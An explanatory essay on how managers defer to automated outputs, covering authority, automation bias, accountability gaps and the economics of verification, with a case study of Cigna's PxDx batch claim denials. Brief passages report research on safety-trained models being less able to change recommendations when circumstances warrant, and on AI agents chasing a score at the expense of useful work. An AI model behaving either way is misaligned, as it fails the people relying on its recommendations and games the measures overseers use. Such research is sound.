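# Deferring to automation in corporate hierarchies: how efficiency pressure changes roles and accountability

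## How companies divide work, review and responsibility

Large companies usually divide the work of preparing, checking and authorising a decision between ranks, so an insurance claim, a consulting report or a software change passes several people before it takes effect. Automated systems now do more and more of the initial analysis, while employees approve, correct or explain the output. *Deference* means accepting an automated output without forming an independent judgement of it. It saves time, which is often why the company bought the system, and in some settings it gives better results than a human second opinion would. But when an output is wrong, the employee who approved it may have had no way to notice, and the people who could have prevented the error may never have to explain themselves.

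### One document, three people

Suppose a bank is deciding whether to lend to a furniture maker. An analyst spends two days on the firm's accounts, phones its finance director about a dip in orders, builds a forecast and writes a six-page memo recommending the loan. Her manager reads it, asks why the forecast has orders recovering by spring, and makes her redo one table. A credit director then spends ten minutes on the memo and signs it.

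The analyst contributes knowledge, because she is the only one of the three who has worked through the accounts, and she knows which of her figures are solid and which she partly guessed. The manager's job is to catch errors. He does this partly through *verification*, which is work done to find out whether an output is right, such as recalculating a ratio or opening the accounts himself. He also relies on his judgement of the analyst, since he has read forty of her memos and knows that she is careful with arithmetic and optimistic about sales.

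The director contributes authority. Her *sign-off*, the formal approval of an output by a named person or rank, commits the bank's money. The signature doesn't show how much verification preceded it, if any. It also identifies whom a regulator or shareholder can question first about the decision.

### Formal and real authority

The director makes the final decision but probably has the least information. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision, and explain how one person can have formal authority while another has real authority.

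Their model has a superior and a subordinate who can pick one project from several that look identical until somebody investigates. At least one would be a disaster, so an uninformed person does better to do nothing than to pick at random. With probability *E* the superior learns what every project is worth, and with probability *e* the subordinate does; each can raise the odds by working harder. A superior who knows the projects picks her favourite and gains *B*. If only the subordinate knows them, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average. The number α, above 0 and at most 1, measures how well his choice serves her interests. Leaving out the cost of her own investigation, the superior can expect

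*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The second term covers decisions where the superior rubber-stamps the subordinate's proposal. An uninformed superior approves it because it is worth something on average, while any substitute she chose blind might be the disastrous one. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority. Suppose she informs herself about one proposal in ten and he about nine in ten. She decides 10% of cases on her own judgement and approves his proposals in 81%. In the remaining 9%, neither of them knows enough, and nothing happens.

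Formal authority still has some force. Aghion and Tirole point out that a superior who fears a project will lose money can withhold approval until her subordinate gives her evidence that it won't, provided she can check the evidence. A manager who knows little about a case can still refuse to sign until he sees the source documents. Real authority moves down the hierarchy when a superior has many subordinates or a decision is urgent. Company directors who get involved only once the annual report reaches them usually have little choice but to approve it.

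### Software in the analyst's place

Now suppose the bank buys a system that reads the accounts and drafts the memo in a minute. The director still signs the same form, but the manager's job changes a good deal because he is now the first person to look at the case instead of the second. He can't rely on knowing a colleague's habits, and nobody has phoned the finance director. If he asks the system why orders recover by spring, he has to check that answer too. The memos also arrive faster than any analyst could write them, so each gets less of his time unless the bank adds reviewers.

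Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to this kind of case. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. In the loan example, the director can reject the memo's recommendation, but she is unlikely to choose a smaller loan secured on the factory if the memo never mentions one. A memo that opens with the borrower's growth may also lead her to a different decision from one that opens with its debts. Gans, in *AI as Strategist*, models how AI can gain power in the same way, by influencing decisions, and concludes that it needs less formal authority where it performs best.

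Aghion and Tirole describe a subordinate who has his own interests and works harder when his superior interferes less. Their results on motivation don't apply to software, which has no career to advance. But they also argue that an approver who knows less than the source of a proposal will mostly approve it, and that applies when the source is software too.

Park also adds the vendor, a party that the old hierarchy didn't have. The bank can reword its prompts and rearrange its workflow, but the vendor's training limits what the model will recommend. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after the training that gives a model values such as safety and honesty, using 20 decision scenarios with two options each. The version with this training was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to. These experiments measured what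 models recommend, not how often managers follow the recommendations.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce its risks. To be an effective check, a manager needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to act on it, and the company has to provide time and a clear division of duties. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving someone responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates only an illusion of control.

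### Advising, deciding unless overridden, acting alone

How much the manager matters also depends on what happens if he does nothing. If the system *advises*, the memo sits in his queue until he decides. If the system *decides unless overridden*, the loan goes through unless he stops it. If the system *acts alone*, the loan goes through and nobody has the job of reviewing it first, though someone may audit the results months later. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the automated output. The default outcome is usually the main thing to find out about a company, though engineers use finer scales, and *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites one with ten levels.

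Aghion and Tirole describe a human version of the middle arrangement, which they call contingent delegation. The subordinate starts a project without asking, and the superior can halt it later at a cost *c*. She halts it only when she would gain more than *c* by doing so, and lets smaller mistakes stand. For an office reviewer, *c* might be a form to fill in, a delay, or an argument with a boss who is watching the targets.

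A short time limit can make a person's formal authority to override an automated system almost meaningless. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 Iraq war had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, worked with confusing and often incorrect displays, and had too little training. The batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew.

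In an office, too, a system that officially advises comes close to acting alone if a reviewer approves its outputs in bulk without opening them. A company may also leave the decision with a person for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an employer who wants an employee to put effort into learning about the options. In their model, that employer is more likely to let the employee decide and invests less in making the AI reliable.

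### When deference is right

Deference is not a fault in itself. Suppose a system gets 2 files in 100 wrong, and a reviewer working alone would get 10 in 100 wrong. If she substitutes her own answer whenever the two differ, the final error rate rises to 10 in 100, and the company would do better without her review. She improves on the system only if she can tell which of its answers to override. Gaube and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" for correcting the wrong outputs and leaving the sound ones alone. They note that human oversight can itself introduce errors and biases.

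In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which Elish describes, the operators would have done better to defer to the automation. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators mistakenly thought there was too much water and shut them off, and over a third of the uranium core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred the level from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout.

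The case for deferring to the system depends on measurements showing that it is more reliable than the reviewer on the kind of file in front of her. Average accuracy can mislead, because a system that is right on 98% of all loans may do badly on loans to furniture makers.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output, or to overlook a problem it omits, despite available evidence to the contrary. Experiments have found it in pilots and radiologists. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes the usual division into two kinds of error. A manager commits an error of commission if he approves a memo whose revenue figure contradicts the attached accounts. He commits an error of omission if the memo fails to flag a lawsuit documented in the file and he misses it too.

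Jovchevski and colleagues also separate a weak form of automation bias, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees it and follows the system anyway. They regard the weak form as something like negligence and the strong form as a surrender of judgement. They don't count an error as automation bias if the operator had an unreasonable workload. If a manager has two minutes for a memo that takes an hour to check, the fault for a missed error therefore lies with whoever set the pace, not with the manager. People also make the opposite error of rejecting a system that outperforms them after they have seen it make a mistake.

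### Who has to answer

*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. This definition follows Bovens, who argues in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* that an explanation is only information if no consequences can follow. In a hierarchy, a middle manager holds the analyst accountable and is accountable to the director. Software can't take over the analyst's side of that relationship because, although it can generate an explanation, nobody can discipline it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) warn in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that when software displaces people, the accountability they carried may be lost.

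*Liability* is narrower, a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often treat responsibility and liability as the same thing, but either can exist without the other. A bank may pay a settlement while no employee explains what happened, and a manager may lose his job over an error for which he owes no money.

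Even in an all-human hierarchy, so many officials can contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it becomes difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson (1980) named this the *problem of many hands*. For example, the analyst may have only drafted, the manager only reviewed, and the director relied on both. Bovens lists four options for whom an outside body can hold to account: the organisation itself, the person at the top, every member equally, or each member in proportion to what he or she did. He finds the last the fairest, but it requires someone to reconstruct who did what.

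Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues against punishing only individuals, which tends to hit people who could not have prevented the outcome, and against punishing only the organisation, which excuses people who could have. He rejects the defence "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" because it would excuse everyone involved. He also argues that an executive cannot plead ignorance of a particular mistake if mistakes of that kind were probable, as they are when staff have strong incentives to finish fast. Thompson therefore wants companies to name people who answer for the design of the process, meaning who reviews what and with how much time, and who must fix it when it shows signs of failing.

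Automation involves more people in the work, including the vendor's engineers and the managers who chose the product, which adds to the problem of "many hands". It also gives people more excuses. Cooper and colleagues discuss three that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996 alongside many hands: treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and selling software under terms that disclaim liability.

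Elish argues that blame often lands on one person even when there were many contributors. She uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a human who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, which distinguishes the idea from ordinary scapegoating. After the Three Mile Island accident, the press blamed human error in headlines and mentioned the control room's design near the end of the story. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had misclassified the pedestrian and that the Volvo's own automatic braking was disabled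 while Uber's software was driving.

Elish's evidence is a few well-known accidents and their press coverage, so it shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is. She studies public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s, whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not see the malfunction, months of inquiry preceded the publicity, and the press blamed the computer.

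An *accountability gap* exists when an error causes harm and no one who could have prevented it has to answer for it. A crumple zone can hide this gap because someone still takes the blame. Suppose the furniture maker defaults and the bank dismisses the manager, who had two minutes per memo. The gap remains if neither the executive who set that pace nor the vendor that knew the system handled seasonal businesses badly has to explain anything.

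## Why a reviewer may stop checking: the costs and incentives

Checking takes time, and on most files it finds nothing. Whether it is worth doing depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm a missed error does. The company and the reviewer can reach different answers, because the time spent checking and the harm from missed errors affect them differently.

### What a check is worth

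In this section, *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* is the chance that a check detects an error when there is one, *L* is the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* is the cost of the check. A check finds an error with probability *e* × *d*, and each find saves *L*. Checking therefore pays the firm when

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the bank's system now drafts memos for small equipment loans and gets 2% of them wrong. In this invented example, a check catches 80% of the errors and takes $15 of the manager's time, and each missed error costs the bank $5,000. Each check then saves the bank an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $80, more than five times what it costs.

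When the manager misses an error, the bank bears the $5,000 loss. Suppose it traces one missed error in ten back to him and cuts his bonus by $500 each time. A check then saves him 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.1 × $500 = $0.80 on average. The bank also pays for the $15 of his time that a check takes, so the burden on him depends on his workload. If his queue is short, he gives up almost nothing by checking. If he has to clear sixty memos a day, every check puts him further behind, and saving 80 cents gives him little reason to do it. The penalty is also uncertain and may come years later, when the borrower defaults.

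This calculation shows that the formal incentive adds little. It leaves out conscience and professional pride, which lead many people to check carefully even when they would face no penalty for not checking.

A more reliable system makes checking less valuable to both the bank and the manager. If *e* falls to 0.2%, a check is worth $8 to the bank and 8 cents to the manager. The bank then loses $7 on each check, so checking every memo no longer pays. The bank breaks even at an error rate of *c*/(*d* × *L*), or 0.375% here.

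### What sampling buys

The bank can still check some of the memos. If it handles 10,000 a year at the lower error rate, checking all of them costs $150,000 and prevents $80,000 of losses. Checking one in twenty at random costs $7,500 and prevents about $4,000, so the sample also costs more than it saves directly.

In return for the $3,500 it gives up, the bank gets an estimate of the error rate *e*. Its 500 checks should turn up about one error a year if the rate is still 0.2%, and about eight if it has returned to 2%. At 2%, checking everything would leave the bank $650,000 a year better off, so early warning is worth far more than the sample costs.

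A bank that stops sampling because *e* is low can't tell whether it is still low. The error rate can change when the vendor updates the model or when the bank starts lending to a new kind of business. Complaints and defaults reveal some errors, but only late and only if somebody notices them.

Careless checking causes a similar problem, because a sample measures *e* × *d*, not *e* alone. If reviewers start skimming and *d* falls from 80% to 8%, they report 90% fewer errors, just as they would if the system made a tenth as many. The bank can tell which has happened by planting known errors in a few files and counting how many the reviewers find.

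A firm needs a lot of evidence before it can safely stop checking. Lijo (2026) applies a standard statistical bound in *Counting the Bandages*. After *k* audits without an error, a firm can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below roughly 3/*k*. With a break-even rate of 0.375%, the bank would need about 800 clean audits, or 1,000 if its audits miss one error in five. Even if the system's true error rate were 0.2%, the bank would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting no errors in that many audits. It would usually need a larger sample that allows for a few errors.

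### How long to look

A reviewer also decides how thorough to be. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error that is present rises with the minutes spent looking, quickly at first and then more slowly. In his main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, while a missed one takes up 600 minutes of someone's time later. Checking stops being worthwhile when the system's error rate falls below 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

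Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. A reviewer should spend about eleven and a half minutes on each draft if 8.5% of drafts are wrong, and about three and a half if 1.7% are. He catches nine in ten errors in the first case and half in the second, so about 0.85% of drafts go out wrong either way. A better system therefore speeds up the work without making the final output more accurate, until it is good enough that nobody needs to check it. The exact result depends on the assumed detection curve, and Lijo finds that it changes with other curves.

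The reviewer in this model counts the time others will spend on errors he misses as if it were his own, so he has no conflict of interest. He can still do harm by trusting the system too much. If he thinks it is ten times more reliable than it is, he can save about 12 minutes per draft but add 33.5 minutes to the total time, which includes dealing with the extra errors. Trusting it ten times too little adds only about 7 minutes.

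Lijo tested how excessive trust affects an AI reviewer checking briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. It let none through when told the true rate. The experiment used one model with explicit costs in its instructions, so it is not direct evidence about people.

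### Workers who choose whether to check

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, add the conflict of interest. Their worker can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system and pass on the result, or hand it over and verify the result. Working by hand costs the worker *C*<sub>w</sub> and succeeds with probability *p*<sub>w</sub>. The system costs almost nothing and succeeds with probability *p*<sub>a</sub>. Verification with effort *s* costs *C*<sub>v</sub>(*s*) and detects an AI error with probability φ(*s*), after which the worker redoes the task by hand. A task handed to the system therefore succeeds with probability

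*p*<sub>a</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>) × φ(*s*) × *p*<sub>w</sub>.

Workers differ in *execution efficiency*, which lowers their cost of doing the task by hand, and *verification reliability*, which makes them more likely to catch an error with a given amount of effort. Each worker gains *b*<sub>W</sub> from a success, loses ℓ<sub>W</sub> from a failure and bears the full cost of the effort. In the main examples, the firm has more at stake than the worker and bears only part of that cost. It judges workers by results and doesn't control how they get them. The basic model also assumes that workers know how reliable the system is and that extra verification brings diminishing returns at a rising cost.

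A worker who hands over a task will verify the result if some level of effort satisfies

(1 − *p*<sub>a</sub>) × φ(*s*) × [(*b*<sub>W</sub> + ℓ<sub>W</sub>)*p*<sub>w</sub> − *C*<sub>w</sub>] > *C*<sub>v</sub>(*s*).

This is the condition *e* × *d* × *L* > *c* again, with the worker's personal stake in place of the firm's loss.

Workers who are poor at verification hand the task to the system without checking its output if they are slow at the task, and keep doing it themselves if they are fast. The rest hand it over and verify the output. The boundaries between these groups are sharp, so two workers with almost the same skill can behave quite differently, and a small change in the system can move a worker from one group to another.

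In an illustrative example from Huang and colleagues, a sensible choice for the worker can hurt the firm. Working by hand succeeds 75% of the time, and the system succeeds 65% of the time. A worker of moderate speed who is poor at verification gains 1.1 units by handing over the task unchecked, because the effort she saves outweighs her share of the extra failures. The firm loses 1.85 units. A colleague who works at the same speed but is much better at verification catches about 40% of the system's errors. She succeeds slightly more often with the system than by hand, and the firm gains about 0.6 units. Both workers fully understand the system, so neither has the automation bias that psychologists look for.

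The model therefore changes which workers a firm should value. Before the system arrives, only execution efficiency matters. Afterwards, good verification can lift a slow worker above the firm's standard, and poor verification can drop a fast one below it.

A better system can lead to worse results. With the same illustrative numbers, suppose a fast worker who is poor at verification succeeds 75% of the time when she does the task by hand. If the system's success rate is 65%, she keeps doing the task herself because the time saved by using the system wouldn't make up for the additional failures. If the system's rate rises to 70%, the time saved does make up for them, so she hands over the task unchecked and her success rate drops to 70%. A small improvement in her verification skill can have a similar effect by leading her to rely on the system before she is good enough to catch its errors.

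Huang and colleagues also try several changes to the model. If the firm can see verification and pays for it, more workers verify. If workers overrate the system, more of them hand over tasks they should have done themselves. The variation closest to a daily quota is a tight time limit, which can rule out both manual work and thorough verification. Workers who would have preferred to do the task by hand are then left with unchecked delegation.

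The model covers one worker with fixed abilities doing one task. It leaves out second reviewers, learning, the loss of skill when people stop doing the work, and false alarms, in which a reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong one. Huang and colleagues fitted it to 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. The clinician got 44.7% of cases fully right alone and 39.5% with AI assistance, while the AI alone got 36.8%. They first excluded the cases where the clinician had overridden a correct AI output. They present this as a demonstration of how to fit the model rather than a test of it.

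### Paying for speed

A bank can easily count the memos a manager clears in a day, but it can't easily measure how carefully the manager checked them, because a careful check and a quick glance end in the same signature. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why rewarding managers for the number of memos they clear can lead them to stop checking carefully.

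The worker in their model divides his attention among several tasks and finds effort equally burdensome on each. He therefore spends the next minute on whichever task pays more for it. If clearing another memo earns a bonus and another minute of scrutiny earns nothing, he clears memos. The bank can't balance this with a bonus for scrutiny because it can't measure scrutiny, so the only change it can make through pay is to reduce the reward for speed.

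Holmstrom and Milgrom find that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract in this setting is a fixed wage with no bonus. This result depends on people being willing to do some work without incentives and to divide it between tasks as the employer wishes. A manager on a fixed salary has no financial reason to hurry. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to factories, where piece rates are relatively rare and often come with careful monitoring of quality. They also discuss the argument that teachers whose pay depends on test scores will neglect students' curiosity and writing.

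Threats discourage scrutiny in the same way as bonuses. A productivity score for doctors who sign insurance denials, or a staff target tied to a forecast, can lead reviewers to check less carefully even if nobody is paid extra.

Automation probably makes the problem worse. When the analyst spent two days writing a memo, she did much of the scrutiny while writing it, because she couldn't build a forecast without reading the accounts. Once software writes the memo, scrutiny becomes a separate task that an employee can skip without delaying anything.

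Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. The bank could pay one employee partly by the number of memos processed, and another a fixed salary to examine a random sample of them. This stops working if the bank then gives the examiner a daily target for files.

### Exceptions that nobody sends up

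Companies have long sent experts only the difficult cases so that they don't have to check everything. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, shows why this makes sense. Finding the person who knows how to solve a given problem takes effort, but it would be wasteful for everyone to learn everything. Junior workers therefore learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialists.

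This depends on the junior worker noticing that a case is beyond him. Suppose 10 of every 100 loan files are hard, and a junior analyst recognises all 10 and takes them to the credit director. The bank then replaces him with a system that drafts all 100 memos in the same confident tone, gets 4 of the hard ones wrong and flags none of the 10. The director now has no reason to open any of the hard files. If she samples 5 of the 100 files at random, she will miss all 4 errors about four times in five.

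Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, extend Garicano's model to AI systems whose errors look like correct output, so workers can verify that output only within their own area of knowledge. In their model, if AI takes over the junior workers' tasks, the firm does best to hire fewer but more knowledgeable juniors, because they now have to validate the output and decide what to pass on. If AI only assists the juniors, the firm can hire people who know less.

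Xu and colleagues also find that, as the technology improves, the number of workers per expert first falls and then rises. A firm that cuts its senior staff early may therefore have too few people to handle exceptions when it needs them most. The finding describes what a firm should do to maximise its profits, but it doesn't show that firms under pressure to cut costs actually do it.

Automation may also erode the expertise that reviewers need. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) models a hierarchy based on who can monitor whom, in which knowledge gained on one task helps a person evaluate similar tasks. If the same holds at the bank, a manager who never works through a set of accounts will gradually get worse at judging memos about them. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that when a company automates its entry-level work, it also removes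 the work through which future reviewers would have learned.

### When checking costs as much as doing the work

A tool saves money only if producing and checking its output costs less than doing the work by hand. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), the cost of checking can limit the use of AI in regulated firms more than the frequency of errors does. If software copies a figure from a form into a database, a clerk can compare the two in seconds, so the tool saves money even if she checks every figure. When a task consists mostly of judgement, checking a decision costs nearly as much as making it, so full review cancels most of the saving.

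Suppose that properly verifying a loan memo takes 90% of the time needed to write one. A bank that verifies every memo can save at most 10% of the writing time. If it reports saving 80%, it has either found a much faster way to check or stopped most of the checking. *The Checking Problem* recommends asking vendors whether a system can detect its own errors and whether its citations can be traced, since a reviewer can't tell from a high accuracy score alone which outputs to check.

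Verification can also make up for a cheaper system's errors. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) gives a numerical example with a cheap model that is wrong 20% of the time before verification and a more expensive one that is wrong 13% of the time. The cheap model is the better choice if fewer than about a quarter of users have a lot to lose from an error, because users verify more to compensate. If a company buys the cheap model for this reason but leaves its staff no time to verify, they cannot make up for the extra errors.

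Catalini and colleagues expect this pressure to grow. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of automating a task, but verification takes human time, which limits how far its cost can fall. So there are more and more tasks that a system can do but nobody can afford to verify. Firms gain by using unverified systems on those tasks, and others bear part of the cost. Catalini and colleagues also warn against relying on a second AI system to check the first, because both may miss the same errors.

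Their argument is theoretical and depends on verification remaining laborious, which isn't true of all work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives mathematical proofs and formally verified code as examples of output that can be checked automatically. It contrasts these with open-ended research, which needs either a highly trusted worker or intensive oversight. A loan memo falls between the two because software can recalculate the ratios, but someone still has to ask the finance director why orders fell.

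### Would a rational firm fix the incentives itself?

An economist might object that the bank in the first example should change the manager's incentives until he checks, because each skipped check costs the bank $65 on average.

Harsher penalties are a poor way to do this. If a check costs the manager the full $15 in effort and lost bonus, and the bank still traces only one missed error in ten, it would have to set the penalty for a traced error at $9,375. That is nearly twice the bank's own loss, and few people would take the job on those terms. If the bank traced every missed error, a $937.50 penalty would be enough, but tracing also costs money. According to *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), an employer who verifies work only some of the time saves on verification, but a worker who expects few checks may not keep to the contract.

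The bank has better options, such as dropping the daily target, planting errors to measure *d*, or giving a separate team time to examine a sample. It can also pay for visible verification, as in Huang and colleagues' extension, as long as it doesn't reward managers just for leaving files open on their screens. The objection is therefore right that automation doesn't inevitably lead to unchecked output.

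Leaving some output unchecked is also efficient, as in the example with a 0.2% error rate. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models owners who pay for verification to stop AI agents from chasing a score at the expense of useful work, and finds that they don't necessarily buy too little. Without a risk common to all firms, a small coordinated cut in verification would even raise overall welfare. With such a risk, verification also makes losses less likely. Moving a little spending from AI capacity to verification raises welfare even where adding verification alone would not. The model is about controlling AI agents, so it supports the objection only by analogy when the problem is a hurried human reviewer.

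The objection is weakest when somebody else bears the loss. Suppose a wrong memo still does $5,000 of damage, but $4,500 of it falls on a business that the bank wrongly turned down and that never complains. The bank loses only $500, so a check is worth $8 to it and skipping the check is rational. Better incentives for the manager wouldn't help, because a manager who skips the check is already doing what the bank wants.

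The objection also treats the bank as a single person, but the executive who bought the system has his own incentives. The staff savings appear in this year's budget, while losses from errors may appear years later in another department's. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning applies to him as much as to the manager, since his employer measures the savings but not the scrutiny. The owners could correct this if they knew *e* and *d*, but a company that has stopped sampling can't give them either number.

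## Cigna's PxDx system: batch sign-off of claim denials

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, covers or administers plans for about 18 million people. More than a decade ago it adopted PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system that picks out claims that don't meet Cigna's rules on medical necessity. Company doctors then sign the denials in batches. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum exposed the practice in March 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former Cigna staff. Cigna disputes much of their account, and a lawsuit over PxDx is set for trial in November 2027.

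### How a claim becomes a denial

When an insurer wants to refuse a claim on medical grounds, a nurse normally screens it and a staff doctor, called a medical director, decides. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial this way could cost a few hundred dollars. Many routine tests cost no more than that, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay for them. Before PxDx, then, Cigna paid many of these claims without a doctor analyzing them.

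Alan Muney, a former pediatrician whom Cigna recruited to find savings, reduced what it cost the company to deny a claim. His team drew up a list of tests and procedures, with the conditions for which Cigna would pay for each. A clinic or laboratory sends Cigna a claim with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. If the procedure is on the list, software checks whether the diagnosis is one of the conditions listed for it. Cigna pays automatically if it is; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, who signs the denial. The patient receives a letter and can appeal.

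If the list accepts a vitamin D test for osteoporosis but not for tiredness, whether Cigna pays for the same test on the same patient depends on which code the clinic typed. According to Healthcare Dive, Cigna applies PxDx to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* gives dermabrasion, chemical peels and vitamin D screening as examples.

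Cigna and its former employees disagree about what happens before the doctor signs. Cigna's lawyers wrote in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, that the medical director reviews the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and can then approve the denial if he agrees with it. Their description doesn't include opening the patient's medical record. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records and used no medical judgement. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Muney also said that no doctor or nurse reviews these claims.

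State regulators told ProPublica that they expect a medical director to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and apply his own expertise. California requires a "thorough, fair and objective" investigation and lets only a qualified clinician deny care as medically unnecessary. Maryland's insurance regulator said a director who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to meet the state's requirements. A former Cigna executive who helped devise the system said he and his colleagues thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, but the company's lawyers approved it.

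### 300,000 denials in about 100 hours

ProPublica reported, based on internal Cigna documents, that the company's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the same work would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna's existing staff could hardly have spared those hours. Rucker and Armstrong (2024) report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that the company sent a monthly productivity spreadsheet to more than 70 medical directors. If 70 doctors had split the 25,000 hours equally, each would have spent about 350 hours on PxDx claims, roughly all the hours a full-time doctor works in two months.

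A few doctors signed most of the denials. In January and February 2022, one medical director rejected 121,000 claims, a second more than 80,000 and a third more than 63,000. The first director's denials took about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each, and would have taken about five years of full-time work at five minutes each.

Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate, but its lawyers gave no other number when they disputed it in the joint report. Even if the true average were ten times as long, a doctor would have had only 12 seconds per claim, too little to read a medical record. But the figure doesn't show how many of the denials were wrong.

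An internal Cigna presentation helps explain why the company wanted faster denials. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test, used to detect damage from diabetes and other diseases, to the PxDx list. It was then paying every claim for the test without review. Officials estimated that PxDx would deny more than 17,800 of these claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A review costing a few hundred dollars would have cost more than it saved, but a batch signature costs almost nothing. Cigna acknowledged in the presentation that the denials would "create a negative customer experience", but it added the test.

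The company also had little financial reason to look for mistakes. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Even if every nerve-test denial had been wrong and every appeal had succeeded, Cigna would have paid back only about $120,000 of the $2.4 million, plus the cost of handling the appeals. Patients, clinics and laboratories would have borne the rest, like the businesses the bank wrongly turned down in the earlier example.

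### Cigna's defence

Cigna called ProPublica's report "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a press release, Cigna Healthcare (2023) describes PxDx as a way to speed up payments to clinicians for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. The Cigna Group says on a fact page that it automatically approves and pays 94% of PxDx claims, and that PxDx denials make up less than 1% of all its claims.

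These percentages are compatible with ProPublica's count. If 300,000 denials were less than 1% of the total, Cigna handled more than 30 million claims in those two months, which is plausible for an insurer of its size. Speed is a better reason for the automatic approvals than for the denials. Cigna could approve the matching claims instantly and still pay the others or give them a full review. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, told ProPublica that the company used to pay the nonmatching claims and then stopped.

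Cigna also argues that PxDx does limited harm. In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Cigna hit with class action alleging it used an algorithm*, the company pointed out that the review follows treatment, so it denies payment but not care. Cigna adds on its fact page that providers in its network should not bill the patient after a PxDx denial. That protects many patients, but the clinic or laboratory goes unpaid for work it has already done. Patients who go outside the network may still have to pay.

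In the same statement, Cigna described PxDx as an industry-standard review, similar to processes that the federal Medicare agency and other insurers have used for years. ProPublica distinguishes PxDx from the Medicare and Medicaid system, which automatically blocks payment for wrongly coded claims but doesn't reject claims on medical grounds.

Cigna says that PxDx is simple sorting technology that matches codes and does not use algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In ordinary computing usage, a fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm. Cigna's point about AI is stronger, since Muney described a list that people wrote, not a model that learned from data. With either kind of software, though,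 the doctor who signs has to accept the output or find some way to check it.

### The vitamin D test

ProPublica opened its story with Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician who had bone pain. Cigna sent him a letter, signed by a medical director, refusing to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid.

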